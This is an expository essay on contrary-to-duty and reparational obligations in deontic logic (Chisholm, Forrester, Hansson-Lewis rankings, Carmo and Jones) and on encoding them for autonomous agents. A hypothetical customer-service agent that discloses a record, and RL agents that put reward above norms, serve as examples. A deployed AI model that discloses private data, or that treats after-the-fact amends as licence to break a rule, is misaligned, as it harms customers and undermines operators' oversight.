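# Encoding norms with reparational obligations for autonomous agents

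## Norms that say what to do after a violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies when someone has violated another obligation. For example, library rules usually require borrowers to return their books by the due date and to pay a fine if they don't. Ordinary morality has many more such obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* mentions the duty to apologise to a friend one has hurt, and the duty to call someone if one is about to break a promise to them. The European Union's AI Act, its main statute on artificial intelligence, also contains several, including a duty to take corrective action after a breach, according to *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025).

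Rules about what to do after a violation exist because people sometimes neglect their duties, and what they do next still matters. Autonomous agents break rules too. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that is required to stop at stop signs but runs one because its brakes have failed. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as they can, often violate human norms because they put reward first. An autonomous agent therefore needs guidance for situations that would not arise if it had followed its original rule. Writing that guidance in a form a program can use is hard, mostly because of the relation between the original duty and the new one.

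### The vocabulary

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something, and it still applies if an agent violates it. Norms may be ethical (help an injured person), social (keep to the right lane when not passing) or legal (stop at a red light). These examples come from *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024). An obligation requires something, and a prohibition is an obligation not to do something. A permission can simply mean that no norm forbids an action, or it can mark an exception, a case in which an obligation or prohibition does not apply. The paper allows only permissions that mark exceptions.

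Norms often carry a condition. Logicians write O(b|a) for "given a, b is obligatory", so the rule that drivers must stop at a red light becomes O(stop|red light). An agent violates a conditional norm when a is true and b is not, so a driver cannot violate this rule while the light is green.

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a conditional obligation whose condition amounts to the violation of another obligation, called the primary obligation. Fulfilling it need not repair the wrong. In Forrester's "gentle murderer", a much-discussed case from 1984, one ought not to kill, but if one kills, one ought to kill gently, which compensates nobody. A reparational obligation is a contrary-to-duty obligation whose fulfilment counts as making amends, as an apology or a repayment might. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*,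 observe that reparatory obligations cannot be atemporal. Amends come after the wrong, whereas the gentleness is part of the killing. International law also distinguishes limiting damage from making amends. A state in breach of an obligation must cease the wrongful conduct, a duty that arises only once there is a breach, according to the United Nations commentary on state responsibility. The state must also make full reparation for the injury.

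A sanction, by contrast, is a penalty that someone other than the violator imposes. The library fine can be an obligation or a sanction, depending on how the library words it. If the late borrower must pay at the desk, the borrower has an obligation. If the librarian deducts the money from a deposit, the borrower owes nothing and suffers a sanction. When the librarian has a duty to deduct it, the late return creates an obligation for the librarian. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe a scenario with this structure, in which one agent ought to punish another who has not done as told.

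Repair and sanction can also work in sequence. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) gives the example of a plaza where littering is forbidden. An agent that drops garbage should pick it up, and if it does, a punishment may be unnecessary. The paper therefore adds a second norm, which is activated when an agent litters and deactivated when the agent picks up the garbage. This norm has a deadline some time steps later and a fine for agents that miss it. The paper's list of the parts of a norm includes the repair and the punishment as separate items, along with the conditions that activate and deactivate the norm, the condition for fulfilling or violating it, and the deadline. By contrast, *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017), which concerns a markup language for legal rules, groups sanctions and corrections together as "penalty statements".

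### Exceptions remove a duty, violations do not

Suppose a holiday village has three rules about its cottages. There must be no fence. If there is a fence, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. This example, from Prakken and Sergot's *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, separates two kinds of rule that look alike. The second and third rules both begin with "if" and concern cottages with fences.

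The ban on fences does not apply to cottages by the sea, so an owner there who puts up a fence has violated nothing. An inland owner who puts up a white fence complies with the colour rule but still violates the ban, and has to pay if the village fines people for having fences. A logic in which the colour rule overrides the ban, as the seaside rule does, cannot express that this fine is due.

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), however, built a logic of reparational obligations on the intuition that a contrary-to-duty obligation is a special kind of normative exception. That description is safe only if this kind of exception leaves the primary obligation in force. Otherwise, the inland owner's fence would not count as a violation.

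International lawyers have had to settle the same point for states. Under the United Nations' *Article 29. Continued duty of performance*, a breach creates new legal relations between the wrongdoing state and those it wronged, but the original obligation remains. Even a state that has stopped the wrongful conduct and made full reparation must still perform it. A state injured by a material breach of a bilateral treaty may choose to terminate the treaty, in which case the duty ends because of that choice rather than the breach itself.

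After an agent violates a duty, its behaviour can therefore still count as a violation, and the duty can still apply to what the agent does next. The designers of these logics disagree about whether fully repaired behaviour counts as lawful.

### Norms and safety constraints

Engineers have good tools for enforcing safety constraints, which are conditions that must hold throughout every run of a system, such as "the arm never moves while a person is inside the cage". If the arm does move then, the system has failed, and the constraint does not specify what to do next. Norms are different, according to Neufeld and colleagues, because they define ideal behaviour, which may differ from how an agent actually behaves. An agent that breaches a norm keeps running and has new duties because of the breach.

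Shea-Blymyer shows a problem with using a logic of necessity to express norms. If the stop-sign rule is written as "in every accessible world the car stops at the stop sign", then there is no accessible world in which the car fails to stop. Nobody can violate a rule of that form, so a further rule about what to do after a violation would never apply.

*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, examines what happens when a primary obligation and its contrary-to-duty obligation are combined into a single test that each run of an agent either passes or fails. One natural test, which the paper calls full compliance, passes only runs that violate nothing. The contrary-to-duty obligation never comes into force in those runs, so deleting it doesn't change which runs pass. Weakening the test does not obviously help. The other natural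 test, weak compliance, also passes runs where the agent violated the primary obligation and then fulfilled the contrary-to-duty one, but apart from some special cases, the primary obligation can then be deleted without changing which runs pass.

The paper proves both results and illustrates them with a small game in which a merchant crosses a map to sell goods at a market. The merchant must avoid dangerous areas, and if it enters one it must negotiate, which means giving its goods to the bandits. The full-compliance test amounts to "never be in danger", and since the merchant cannot avoid danger on its way out, it can never leave home. Under weak compliance, it may walk through both dangerous areas as long as it hands over its goods. The person who wrote the norms wanted a merchant that avoids danger when it can and negotiates otherwise, and neither test produces that behavior. The argument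 does not depend on this toy map, which on its own is not much evidence about real systems.

### An agent that discloses a record

Consider an invented case. A company runs a software agent that answers customers' questions and can read their records. The company gives it these norms:

- The agent must not disclose a customer's record.
- If it discloses a record, it must tell the customer before midnight.
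- If it misses midnight, it must stop work and report to its operator.

If d means disclosing a record, n means telling the customer before midnight, s means stopping and r means reporting, the norms are O(not d), O(n|d) and O(s and r|d and not n). This shorthand includes the deadline in n without representing time separately, and it doesn't define O or specify which conclusions a program may draw.

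The ban on disclosure is the primary obligation, and the other two norms are contrary-to-duty obligations. They are also reparational obligations if the company regards telling the customer as amends for the disclosure, and stopping and reporting as amends for the missed deadline. If the operator cuts off the agent's access to the records in response, that is a sanction, and none of these norms requires it.

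| What the agent does | Norms it violates | Amends it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses nothing | None | None needed |
| Discloses a record at 3 pm, tells the customer at 5 pm | The ban on disclosure | Tells the customer in time |
| Discloses a record at 3 pm, tells nobody, stops and reports at midnight | The ban and the duty to tell the customer | Stops and reports, for the missed deadline |
| Discloses a record at 3 pm, tells nobody, works on | All three | None |

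The ban remains in force in every row. An agent that told the customer at 5 pm still may not disclose another record at 6 pm, or the same one again.

Like real norms, these leave some things open. They don't specify whether the agent still has to tell the customer after the midnight deadline, and a drafter could decide either way. The *Normative Requirements Vocabulary*, a set of terms for labelling legal requirements from the French computing institute Inria, has one class for requirements to achieve something that persist after they are violated and another for those that don't. It is also unclear whether stopping and reporting makes up for the disclosure itself or only for the silence that followed it.

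### Four demands on an encoding

An encoding translates norms into a notation that a program can reason with or learn from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nine requirements that the logicians Carmo and Jones proposed in 2002 for any adequate treatment of contrary-to-duty obligations. Several concern how faithfully the formulas represent the sentences. For instance, no formula should follow from the others. Four requirements matter most for an agent that has to act, and the first three come from Carmo and Jones's list.

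The norms must stay consistent when the facts include a violation. If the disclosure example also includes the sensible norm that an agent that discloses nothing should not send notices of disclosure, the obvious translation into standard deontic logic makes it both obligatory and forbidden to tell the customer at 3 pm. This is a version of Chisholm's paradox. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so the agent could then derive a duty to publish the whole database.

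An encoding must also keep the violation of the primary obligation on record. One way to avoid contradictions is to withdraw old conclusions when new facts arrive. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe the usual drawback, called the drowning problem: once there is a fence, the program no longer derives that there should be none. In the disclosure example, the ban would vanish at 3 pm, just when it became relevant. The operator's log would then show that the agent owes a customer a message, but not that anything had gone wrong. A formal notion of obligation is not enough to guarantee this record. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) works out how actions create and change obligations in the situation calculus, a logic of actions and their effects, but leaves explicit violation markers, and the duties they would trigger, to future work.

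The agent also needs guidance after a violation. At one minute past three, it can no longer comply with the ban for that record, so "do not disclose it" is no use as guidance, although the agent still should not have disclosed it. The agent needs the unconditional conclusion "tell the customer before midnight", which follows from the conditional norm and the fact of the disclosure. The conclusion has to name something the agent can still do. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and finds that it is not, ought next to see that someone places an order. An encoding that yields only the conditional, or a pair of conflicting duties, does not give the agent this guidance.

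Finally, the encoding must distinguish repaired violations from unrepaired ones. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains that complying with a contrary-to-duty obligation leads to a situation that is better than ignoring it, other things being equal, but still imperfect. Dividing situations into ideal and non-ideal cannot express this difference. All but the first of the agent's four courses of action would count as non-ideal, so an agent that had already disclosed a record would have no reason to tell the customer rather than carry on working. The encoding must also rank a repaired violation below no violation. If disclosing a record and telling the customer by 5 pm is as good as never disclosing it, an agent with anything to gain from disclosure will disclose the record and then send the notice.

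## Why standard deontic logic fails on violated duties

Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition. According to McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction*, it began as an academic discipline with a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. Hilpinen and McNamara write in *Deontic Logic* that its "standard" systems emerged in the 1960s.

Standard deontic logic works with possible situations, called worlds. A world settles every question of fact, such as whether Jones leaves the house and whether he phones first. The logic requires each world to have at least one ideal alternative, which is a world where everything is as it ought to be. O(p), "p is obligatory", is true in a world when p is true in all of its ideal alternatives. p is forbidden when O(not p) is true, and permitted when p is true in at least one ideal alternative.

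"If" here means the material conditional of propositional logic. The formula p → q is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. This convention causes much of the trouble described below.

The arguments in this section use three consequences of this picture. First, O distributes over implication, meaning that if O(p → q) and O(p) hold, then so does O(q), because every ideal world that contains p and p → q also contains q. Second, if p logically implies q, then O(p) implies O(q), a principle called closure. Third, O(p) and O(not p) never hold together, because there is at least one ideal world and no world contains both p and not p. Logicians call this third principle axiom D.

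### Chisholm's four sentences

In December 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a four-page article in the journal *Analysis*, as Ostalé (2014) notes. Its example is still among the first that logicians try on a new deontic logic. In its usual form, a man called Jones has neighbours who need help:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is on his way.
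3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them that.
4. He doesn't go.

The third sentence is the contrary-to-duty obligation. All four sentences can be true together, and none seems to follow from the others. But their most direct translation into standard deontic logic produces a contradiction in two steps.

| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(go) | Sentence 1 |
| 2 | O(go → tell) | Sentence 2 |
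| 3 | not go → O(not tell) | Sentence 3 |
| 4 | not go | Sentence 4 |
| 5 | O(tell) | Lines 1 and 2, by distribution |
| 6 | O(not tell) | Lines 3 and 4, by ordinary "if" reasoning |

Axiom D rules out lines 5 and 6 both being true. Lines 1 and 2 mean that Jones goes and tells in every ideal world, while lines 3 and 4 mean that he tells in none of them. No world can satisfy both conditions.

The translation puts O outside the conditional in line 2 and inside it in line 3, and moving either one doesn't solve the problem. *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* (Won 2021) goes through all the combinations, and each fails. Suppose line 2 becomes go → O(tell). Jones doesn't go, so the conditional is automatically true and follows from line 4. So does "if Jones goes, he ought to steal their car". Now suppose line 3 becomes O(not go → not tell). Jones goes in every ideal world, so the conditional is automatically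 true there, and the formula follows from line 1. So does O(not go → burn their house down).

Redundancy may sound like a logician's complaint, but the choice of formula also changes which orders an agent in Jones's position would derive:

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Defect | Derived duty about telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(go → tell) | not go → O(not tell) | Contradiction | To tell and not to tell |
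| go → O(tell) | not go → O(not tell) | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 | Not to tell |
| O(go → tell) | O(not go → not tell) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 | To tell |
| go → O(tell) | O(not go → not tell) | Both redundancies | None |

Only the second row has the right answer in the last column, and it has the further problem that O(go) and O(not tell) together imply O(go and not tell). Jones therefore ought to turn up unannounced, which sentence 2 was meant to prevent. Logicians call this kind of result the pragmatic oddity. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone who has broken a promise ought to keep it and also apologise for not keeping it.

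According to the encyclopedia, it doesn't help much to keep the original translation and give up axiom D, as someone who believes in genuine moral dilemmas might. O(tell) and O(not tell) still follow, although nothing in the story looks like a dilemma. They combine into O(tell and not tell), and since a contradiction implies everything, closure makes every act both obligatory and forbidden. Jones then has no ideal alternatives, so every statement is vacuously true in all of them.

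### Killing gently

Forrester's gentle murder reaches a contradiction by a shorter route. When Smith kills Jones, the two rules and the fact become:

- O(not kill)
- kill → O(kill gently)
- kill

The last two lines give O(kill gently). Killing gently entails killing, so closure gives O(kill), which contradicts the ban. According to Robinson's *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"* (1986), Forrester used only the two rules, standard deontic logic, a principle for detaching adverbs and a statement of fact.

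Closure is easy to blame here, and it had already been criticized for turning a duty to post a letter into a duty to post it or burn it, a result known as Ross's paradox. Prakken and Sergot keep closure anyway, at least in some restricted form, because a person who knows that killing is forbidden must be able to infer that killing by strangling is forbidden. That seems right, and an agent would need this inference even more than a person does, since nobody can list every way of breaking a rule.

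Another answer concerns the scope of "ought". Sinnott-Armstrong (1985) argues in *A Solution to Forrester's Paradox of Gentle Murder* that if there is a killing, it ought to be gentle, but it doesn't follow that there ought to be a gentle killing. This is plausible for adverbs, but it doesn't help with Chisholm's example, because keeping quiet is not a way of staying at home. Widening the scope, so that the second rule becomes O(kill → kill gently), removes the contradiction. However, the rule then follows from the ban on killing, and it doesn't imply that someone who kills has a duty to do so gently.

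The gentle murder also tests what is probably the most natural response to Chisholm, that the duties in his example hold at different times. *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* (Loewer and Belzer 1983) carefully defends a version of this response. In its counterpart to Chisholm's example, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother, and to call ahead if she buys it. In the paper's system, a person's duties at a given time depend on the best courses of events still open then. While Arabella can still buy the ticket, the best course is to buy it and call, so she ought to call. Once she can't, the best course left is not to call, so she ought not to call. The two duties don't contradict each other because they hold at different times.

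Time labels work well for the agent that discloses a customer's record at 3 pm and must tell the customer by midnight. They cannot separate Smith's two duties because, as Prakken and Sergot point out, the killing and the gentleness happen at the same time. Labeling each duty by when it applies doesn't help either. On that approach, the ban on killing gives way to the duty of gentleness once the killing becomes inevitable. But Smith needs to know how to kill while he can still choose not to, and the ban still applies then, even if he treats the killing as settled.

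The problem also arises in nonviolent cases. Suppose a cottage must not have a dog. If it has no dog, it must not have a warning sign, but if it has a dog, it must have a sign. The cottage has a dog. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that these rules remain inconsistent even in a detailed temporal logic that gives every formula an explicit time, because the time is the same throughout. A rule for a software agent such as "do not disclose a record, but if you disclose one, encrypt it" has the same structure.

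The temporal answer has a drawback even where it works, because in Loewer and Belzer's system whatever is settled is also obligatory. Once Arabella can no longer buy the ticket, it ought to be that she doesn't buy it. They accept this for someone deciding what to do next. For passing judgment, they suggest another operator that looks back to what was obligatory some moments earlier. An agent's designer would need both operators, one to choose the agent's next act and one to record that it did wrong.

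### Detaching a duty from its condition

Many logicians concluded from Chisholm's example that conditional obligation needs its own two-place operator. Loewer and Belzer trace the suggestion to von Wright. With O(tell|go) and O(not tell|not go) in place of the arrows, the four sentences are consistent and none follows from another. But an agent that has to act needs to know what it ought to do now, so the logic needs a rule for getting an unconditional duty out of a conditional one. There are two candidates, and they correspond to lines 5 and 6 of the original contradiction:

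- **Factual detachment:** from a and O(b|a), infer O(b).
- **Deontic detachment:** from O(a) and O(b|a), infer O(b).

Both rules seem reasonable. If Jones stays at home, he ought to keep quiet, and if he ought to go, he ought to do what going requires. But Loewer and Belzer observe that no consistent extension of standard deontic logic can contain both. Chisholm's story would again give Jones a duty to tell and a duty not to tell. An agent that used both rules would get contradictory obligations every time it committed a violation with this structure.

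If a logic has only deontic detachment, as the philosopher David Lewis's systems do, the agent derives duties for a situation it isn't in. Jones, sitting at home, has a duty to announce that he is coming. Likewise, if the disclosure norms include the ban on needless notices, an agent that has just disclosed a record would derive a duty not to tell the customer. Loewer and Belzer argue that O(p) in such a logic describes deontically perfect worlds, and that what happens in those worlds may have little to do with what someone ought to do in this one.

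Factual detachment alone, which Azizah al-Hibri's system has, gives the right obligation after the violation but the wrong one before it. If Arabella is not going to buy the ticket, it implies that she never has a duty to call, even while she is standing at the ticket office with money in her hand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection by Judith DeCew. If someone promises on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and will in fact break the promise, unrestricted factual detachment already yields a duty to apologise on Monday, while the promise can still be kept.

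A logic with neither rule avoids these problems but gives the agent no order about telling. The logician Job van Eck described the dilemma in 1982. Nobody can take a conditional obligation seriously if it never leads to an unconditional one, but if it always does, two such obligations with different conditions and opposite conclusions become inconsistent as soon as both conditions are true.

The usual compromise is to allow factual detachment only once the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. Loewer and Belzer think that this isn't enough. In their example, a man murdered his grandfather, who had left him money in his will. It was settled that the will was valid, and heirs ought to receive what a valid will leaves them, but the court refused to let him inherit because nobody should profit from his own wrong. So Loewer and Belzer also require the condition to be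 "ethically sufficient", which roughly means that no other settled fact would change the verdict. They admit that nobody ever knows every settled fact, and rely on most of them being irrelevant. A programmer would have to specify which facts are relevant.

### Where the fault might lie

Saint Croix and Thomason argue that Chisholm's paradox has had no definitive solution since 1963 because it combines several problems, including how to formalise conditional "oughts" and how unconditional ones vary with context. The proposed repairs fit that view, since each handles part of the problem well.

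Some logicians attribute the problem to the material conditional. Pigozzi and van der Torre consider a stricter "if", on which the conditional holds in every world and not just the actual one. The sentences become consistent and independent, but Jones, who stays at home, still ought to go without telling. A counterfactual "if" ("if Jones were to stay at home, he would have a duty not to tell") has the same defect. Daniel Bonevac proposed a conditional that allows exceptions, under which factual detachment takes precedence when it conflicts with deontic detachment. This gives Jones the single correct instruction, which is not to tell. However, it brings back the drowning problem because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, the duty to tell drops out instead of counting as violated.

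Others think that "ought" is ambiguous. In Carmo and Jones's system of 2002, the promise-breaker ideally ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but actually ought to apologise. These duties don't conflict because they use different operators. The encyclopedia raises the question of which should guide action, since nobody can comply with both. If it is the actual one, an agent could escape almost any duty that has a milder backup, because Carmo and Jones count what a person has decided to do among the fixed facts. Someone who resolves on Monday to break Friday's promise would then have a duty to apologise instead of a duty to keep it. Another approach is to number the operators, with O₁ for primary duties and O₂ for secondary ones. According to Pigozzi and van der Torre, a chain of backups then needs O₃, O₄ and so on, and deleting the first norm turns the second into a primary one, so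 the formulas need relabelling.

Another diagnosis is that the logic treats acts as states of affairs. In the dynamic deontic logic that John-Jules Meyer published in 1988, an act is forbidden if doing it leads to a state of violation, and obligatory if omitting it is forbidden. Jones's duty to tell then applies in the state after he goes, and his duty not to tell applies in the state after he stays at home. The usual reply, from Prakken and Sergot, is that some contrary-to-duty obligations involve no acts, such as the rule that if there is a fence, it must be white. One could answer that the owner has to paint it. A more damaging result, which the encyclopedia develops from a 2008 critique by Albert Anglberger, is that in Meyer's system any sequence of acts that begins with a forbidden one is itself forbidden. So once Jones has stayed at home, both telling and not telling are forbidden,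 and his duties conflict again. Adding an axiom against such conflicts makes matters worse, because it then follows that no possible act is forbidden.

Prakken and Sergot trace the failure to the division of worlds into just two classes, ideal and non-ideal. "If you kill, kill gently" means that some non-ideal worlds are better than others. In *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, Claßen and Delgrande, who want artificial agents to plan with such duties, apply the same idea to Chisholm's case, where staying at home after promising to come is worse than staying at home and keeping quiet, though neither is ideal.

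This is the most promising of the diagnoses, because it explains the gentle murder and the dog as easily as it explains Jones. But ranking worlds does not by itself settle what Jones should be told to do. Won imagines Jones as a firefighter who has missed the last train. He still has a duty to go, he has violated it, and he ought not to say that he is coming. If the ranking covers all worlds, the best ones are those where he goes and says that he is coming, so he ought to say it. If it covers only the worlds still open to him, he ought to keep quiet, but he no longer has a duty to go, so missing the train excuses him.

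## Ranking better and worse situations

A logic of obligation can rank situations instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal ones. Bengt Hansson proposed this in 1969, and David Lewis developed it in the 1970s. In their systems, O(b|a) is true when b holds in all the best of the situations in which a holds. An unconditional O(b) is true when b holds in all the best situations overall. Prakken and Sergot quote Hansson's description of conditional obligations as "secondary, reparational obligations", which apply to someone who has violated a primary one.

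### Chisholm's story as a ranking

Jones can go or stay at home, and he can tell his neighbours that he is coming or keep quiet. That makes four combinations, ranked here from best to worst:

| Rank | What Jones does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Goes and tells |
| 2 | Goes without telling |
| 3 | Stays at home and keeps quiet |
| 4 | Stays at home but says he is coming |

Pigozzi and van der Torre use a ranking of this shape for their own version of the story, which is about fast food. All three norms come out true:

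- O(go): the best situation of all is rank 1, and Jones goes in it.
- O(tell|go): Jones goes in ranks 1 and 2. Rank 1 is better, and he tells in it.
- O(not tell|not go): Jones stays at home in ranks 3 and 4. Rank 3 is better, and he keeps quiet in it.

Jones doesn't go, but this only means that the actual situation is rank 3 or 4, so there is no contradiction. The norms are also independent. For example, swapping ranks 3 and 4 makes the third norm false and leaves the other two true. The method doesn't rely on time, so it works equally well for the gentle murder, where not killing ranks above killing gently, which ranks above killing brutally.

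The norms require rank 1 to be at the top and rank 3 to be above rank 4, but they allow going without telling to be anywhere below rank 1.

### What no longer follows

The main drawback is the loss of factual detachment. Even when Jones stays at home and O(not tell|not go) is true, the best situation is still the one in which he goes and tells, so his unconditional duty is to tell. To get useful guidance, an agent has to include in the condition whatever it can no longer change and ask what is obligatory given that.

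Conditions cannot be freely strengthened either. O(b|a) doesn't imply O(b|a and c). If it did, O(go) would imply O(go|not go). But the logic also loses some reasonable inferences. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) discusses an example from the philosopher John Horty. You ought not to eat with your fingers, you ought to put your napkin on your lap, and if you are served asparagus, you ought to eat it with your fingers. The asparagus rule overrides the rule against eating with your fingers, but you should still use your napkin. The definition of O(b|a) doesn't guarantee this, because the best situations with asparagus could be ones without napkins.

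The same gap appears after violations. Prakken and Sergot imagine someone who ought to go to a neighbour's birthday party and later pay their taxes. If they miss the party, they surely still have to pay their taxes. This follows only if the best situations after a violation resemble the ideal ones as closely as possible, which a bare ranking does not guarantee.

### The disclosure norms

The norms for the agent that can read customers' records produce this order:

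1. The agent discloses nothing.
2. It discloses a record and tells the customer before midnight.
3. It discloses a record, misses midnight, then stops work and reports.
4. It discloses a record, misses midnight and works on.

Before 3 pm all four situations are still possible, and the agent ought not to disclose. After the disclosure, the best one left is the second, so the agent ought to tell the customer. After midnight, the best one left is the third, so it ought to stop and report.

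The full ranking is longer than this list because disclosing, telling, stopping and reporting can each happen or not, which gives sixteen combinations. The norms don't determine whether an agent that stops without reporting has done better than one that reports and keeps working. If the company adds a duty to keep a log, someone has to make sure that the log is still kept in the best situations after a disclosure.

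### Obligations within a context

Prakken and Sergot read O(b|a) as an obligation within a context, meaning what someone treats as settled when deciding what to do. A person deciding how to kill treats the killing as settled. The duty to kill gently belongs to that context but the ban on killing doesn't, so the two never conflict.

They accept the usual compromise on factual detachment, under which a conditional obligation becomes unconditional only once its condition is settled. An agent's determination to do something does not settle that it will. If a software agent is banned from disclosing a record but plans to disclose it at 3 pm, then at 2 pm it still has an unconditional duty not to disclose it, however firm the plan.

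Their reading makes O(a|a) true for every possible a, which is odd. "Given that you kill, you ought to kill" sounds terrible. They reply that it only means that you kill in the best situations in which you kill, which is trivial. Such formulas are harmless if everyone remembers that reading, but a log that printed them would confuse an operator.

Prakken and Sergot are less satisfied with the ranking's failure to rule out some sets of norms that seem inconsistent. Suppose holiday cottages must have no dog, must have a warning sign if there is a dog, and must have no sign, with no exceptions. On a natural reading, these rules are inconsistent if a dog is possible, because the ban on signs should also apply to cottages with dogs. Under the Hansson-Lewis definition they are consistent, since the best cottages have neither a dog nor a sign. A drafter who used the definition to check a set of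 norms would miss the mistake. Prakken and Sergot conclude that the definition needs extending, and that standard model-theoretic devices aren't enough to do it.

### Ideal and actual duties

Carmo and Jones thought the key was what is settled rather than what is better. In their logic, a function assigns to each context the propositions that are obligatory in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the logic also has two kinds of settledness: a fact can be fixed given what the agents have decided to do, or fixed whatever they decide. The first kind yields actual obligations, such as the promise-breaker's duty to apologise, and the second yields ideal ones, such as the duty to keep the promise.

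Both kinds of obligation must concern something that could still either happen or not happen. This requirement avoids a defect of the ranking approach, which makes a past disclosure obligatory simply because nobody can undo it.

Counting decisions as fixed facts gives wrongdoers an easy way out, but the conditions on the function cause more serious trouble. Three of them matter here:

- **Narrowing:** what is obligatory in a context stays obligatory in any narrower context in which it is still possible.
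- **Widening:** if b is obligatory in context a, then "b or not a" is obligatory in any wider context.
- **Relevance:** whether something is obligatory in a context depends only on the situations in that context.

Each looks reasonable. Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, proves that together they are disastrous. In terms of the disclosure example, suppose that the agent ought not to disclose, and consider something unrelated, such as wiping its logs:

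1. Not disclosing is obligatory.
2. By narrowing, it is still obligatory in the context "no disclosure, or no wiping".
3. By widening, "no disclosure, or wiping" is obligatory in general.
4. By narrowing, "no disclosure, or wiping" is obligatory given a disclosure, since wiping is still possible.
5. By relevance, wiping the logs is obligatory given a disclosure.

The argument works for any act that is independent of disclosing, so an agent that broke one rule would be obliged to do practically anything. Logicians call this kind of result deontic explosion. In its classic form, a conflict between two obligations makes everything obligatory, but here a violation is enough to cause the explosion.

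Carmo and Jones had already answered a 1996 version of this argument by weakening another condition, on combining obligations, but the later proof doesn't use that condition. Kjos-Hanssen suggests that narrowing and widening belong to different notions of obligation. In his view, widening is reasonable if anything that holds in all the ideal situations of a context is obligatory. Narrowing is reasonable if a context has essentially one obligation, which is to be in an ideal situation. Both notions start from a function that picks out the ideal situations in each context, and this function yields a preference ordering, which Carmo and Jones had hoped to do without.

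Carmo and Jones published another version in *Carmo and Jones' logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022). Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, finds a limited explosion in it. The argument for this explosion replaces widening with a merging condition, under which whatever is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in their union. In the paper's exam example, if the grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and if it is C or D, it ought to be C. It follows that a student who can no longer get an A ought to get a C, even though a B is still available.

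The disclosure norms have the same structure, with the four outcomes above in place of the grades A to D:

1. Between outcomes 1 and 2, the agent ought to reach 1. Between 3 and 4, it ought to reach 3.
2. By relevance, "1 or 3" is obligatory in both of these contexts.
3. By merging, "1 or 3" is obligatory when all four are open.
4. By narrowing, it is still obligatory once the agent has disclosed a record and only 2, 3 and 4 are left.
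5. By relevance, outcome 3 is obligatory after a disclosure.

The agent therefore ought to keep the customer uninformed until midnight, then stop work and report. But it also has its original duty to tell the customer. The logic is meant for cases like this, so I think the anomaly matters beyond the exam example.

The paper also classifies every finite model of the strongest version of Carmo and Jones's 1997 system. In each model, either nothing is obligatory, only trivial things are, or one situation is forbidden and the only real obligation is to avoid it. Such a system cannot express Jones's duty to go, because that duty excludes two of the four combinations. Kjos-Hanssen verified all the mathematical claims in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The proofs settle what follows from the conditions, but whether a consequence is unacceptable is still a matter of judgment, though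 few people would defend the C.

### Preferences a program can store

A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a graph that compactly stores a ranking of situations. Each node represents a feature of a situation and has a small table of preferences. An arrow from one feature to another means that the preference about the second depends on the first. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* applies this to an invented town that forbids dogs, requires a fence if there is a dog, forbids a fence if there isn't, and requires fences to be white. The graph has an arrow from dogs to fences and another from fences to their colour.

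To find the best situation compatible with the facts, a program can follow the arrows and choose the preferred value of each feature that the facts leave open. If there is a dog, it chooses a fence, and then white paint. The program therefore doesn't have to compare every possible situation. The paper's five features already make 32, and each added yes-or-no feature would double that number.

Each preference in a CP-net compares situations that differ in a single feature, all else being equal. Going is better than staying at home, so going without telling is better than staying at home without telling. This comparison fills the gap in Chisholm's ranking, and the four combinations form the single chain in the table above. But it is also a substantive moral claim that is not in any of Chisholm's sentences. Somebody who thinks an unannounced visit is worse than no visit would need a different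 formalism or different norms.

The ranking also distinguishes explicit permission from the absence of a rule. The town's rules allow cats, so situations with and without a cat are equally good, but no rule mentions bobcats, so situations with and without one can't be compared. Each norm can require only one feature, so "stop and report" must be written as two norms, and a duty to do one thing or another can't be expressed. The paper illustrates its proposal only with this town and doesn't test it on an agent.

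### Choices instead of situations

A ranking of situations leaves out what anyone can do about them. As Pigozzi and van der Torre point out, people may prefer sunshine, but nobody thinks the sun has a duty to shine. Stit logic (short for "sees to it that") attaches obligations to an agent's choices. It represents time as a branching tree, and each complete path through the tree is a history. At each moment, the agent's options divide the histories that are still possible into groups. The agent sees to it that p when p holds in every history compatible with its choice.

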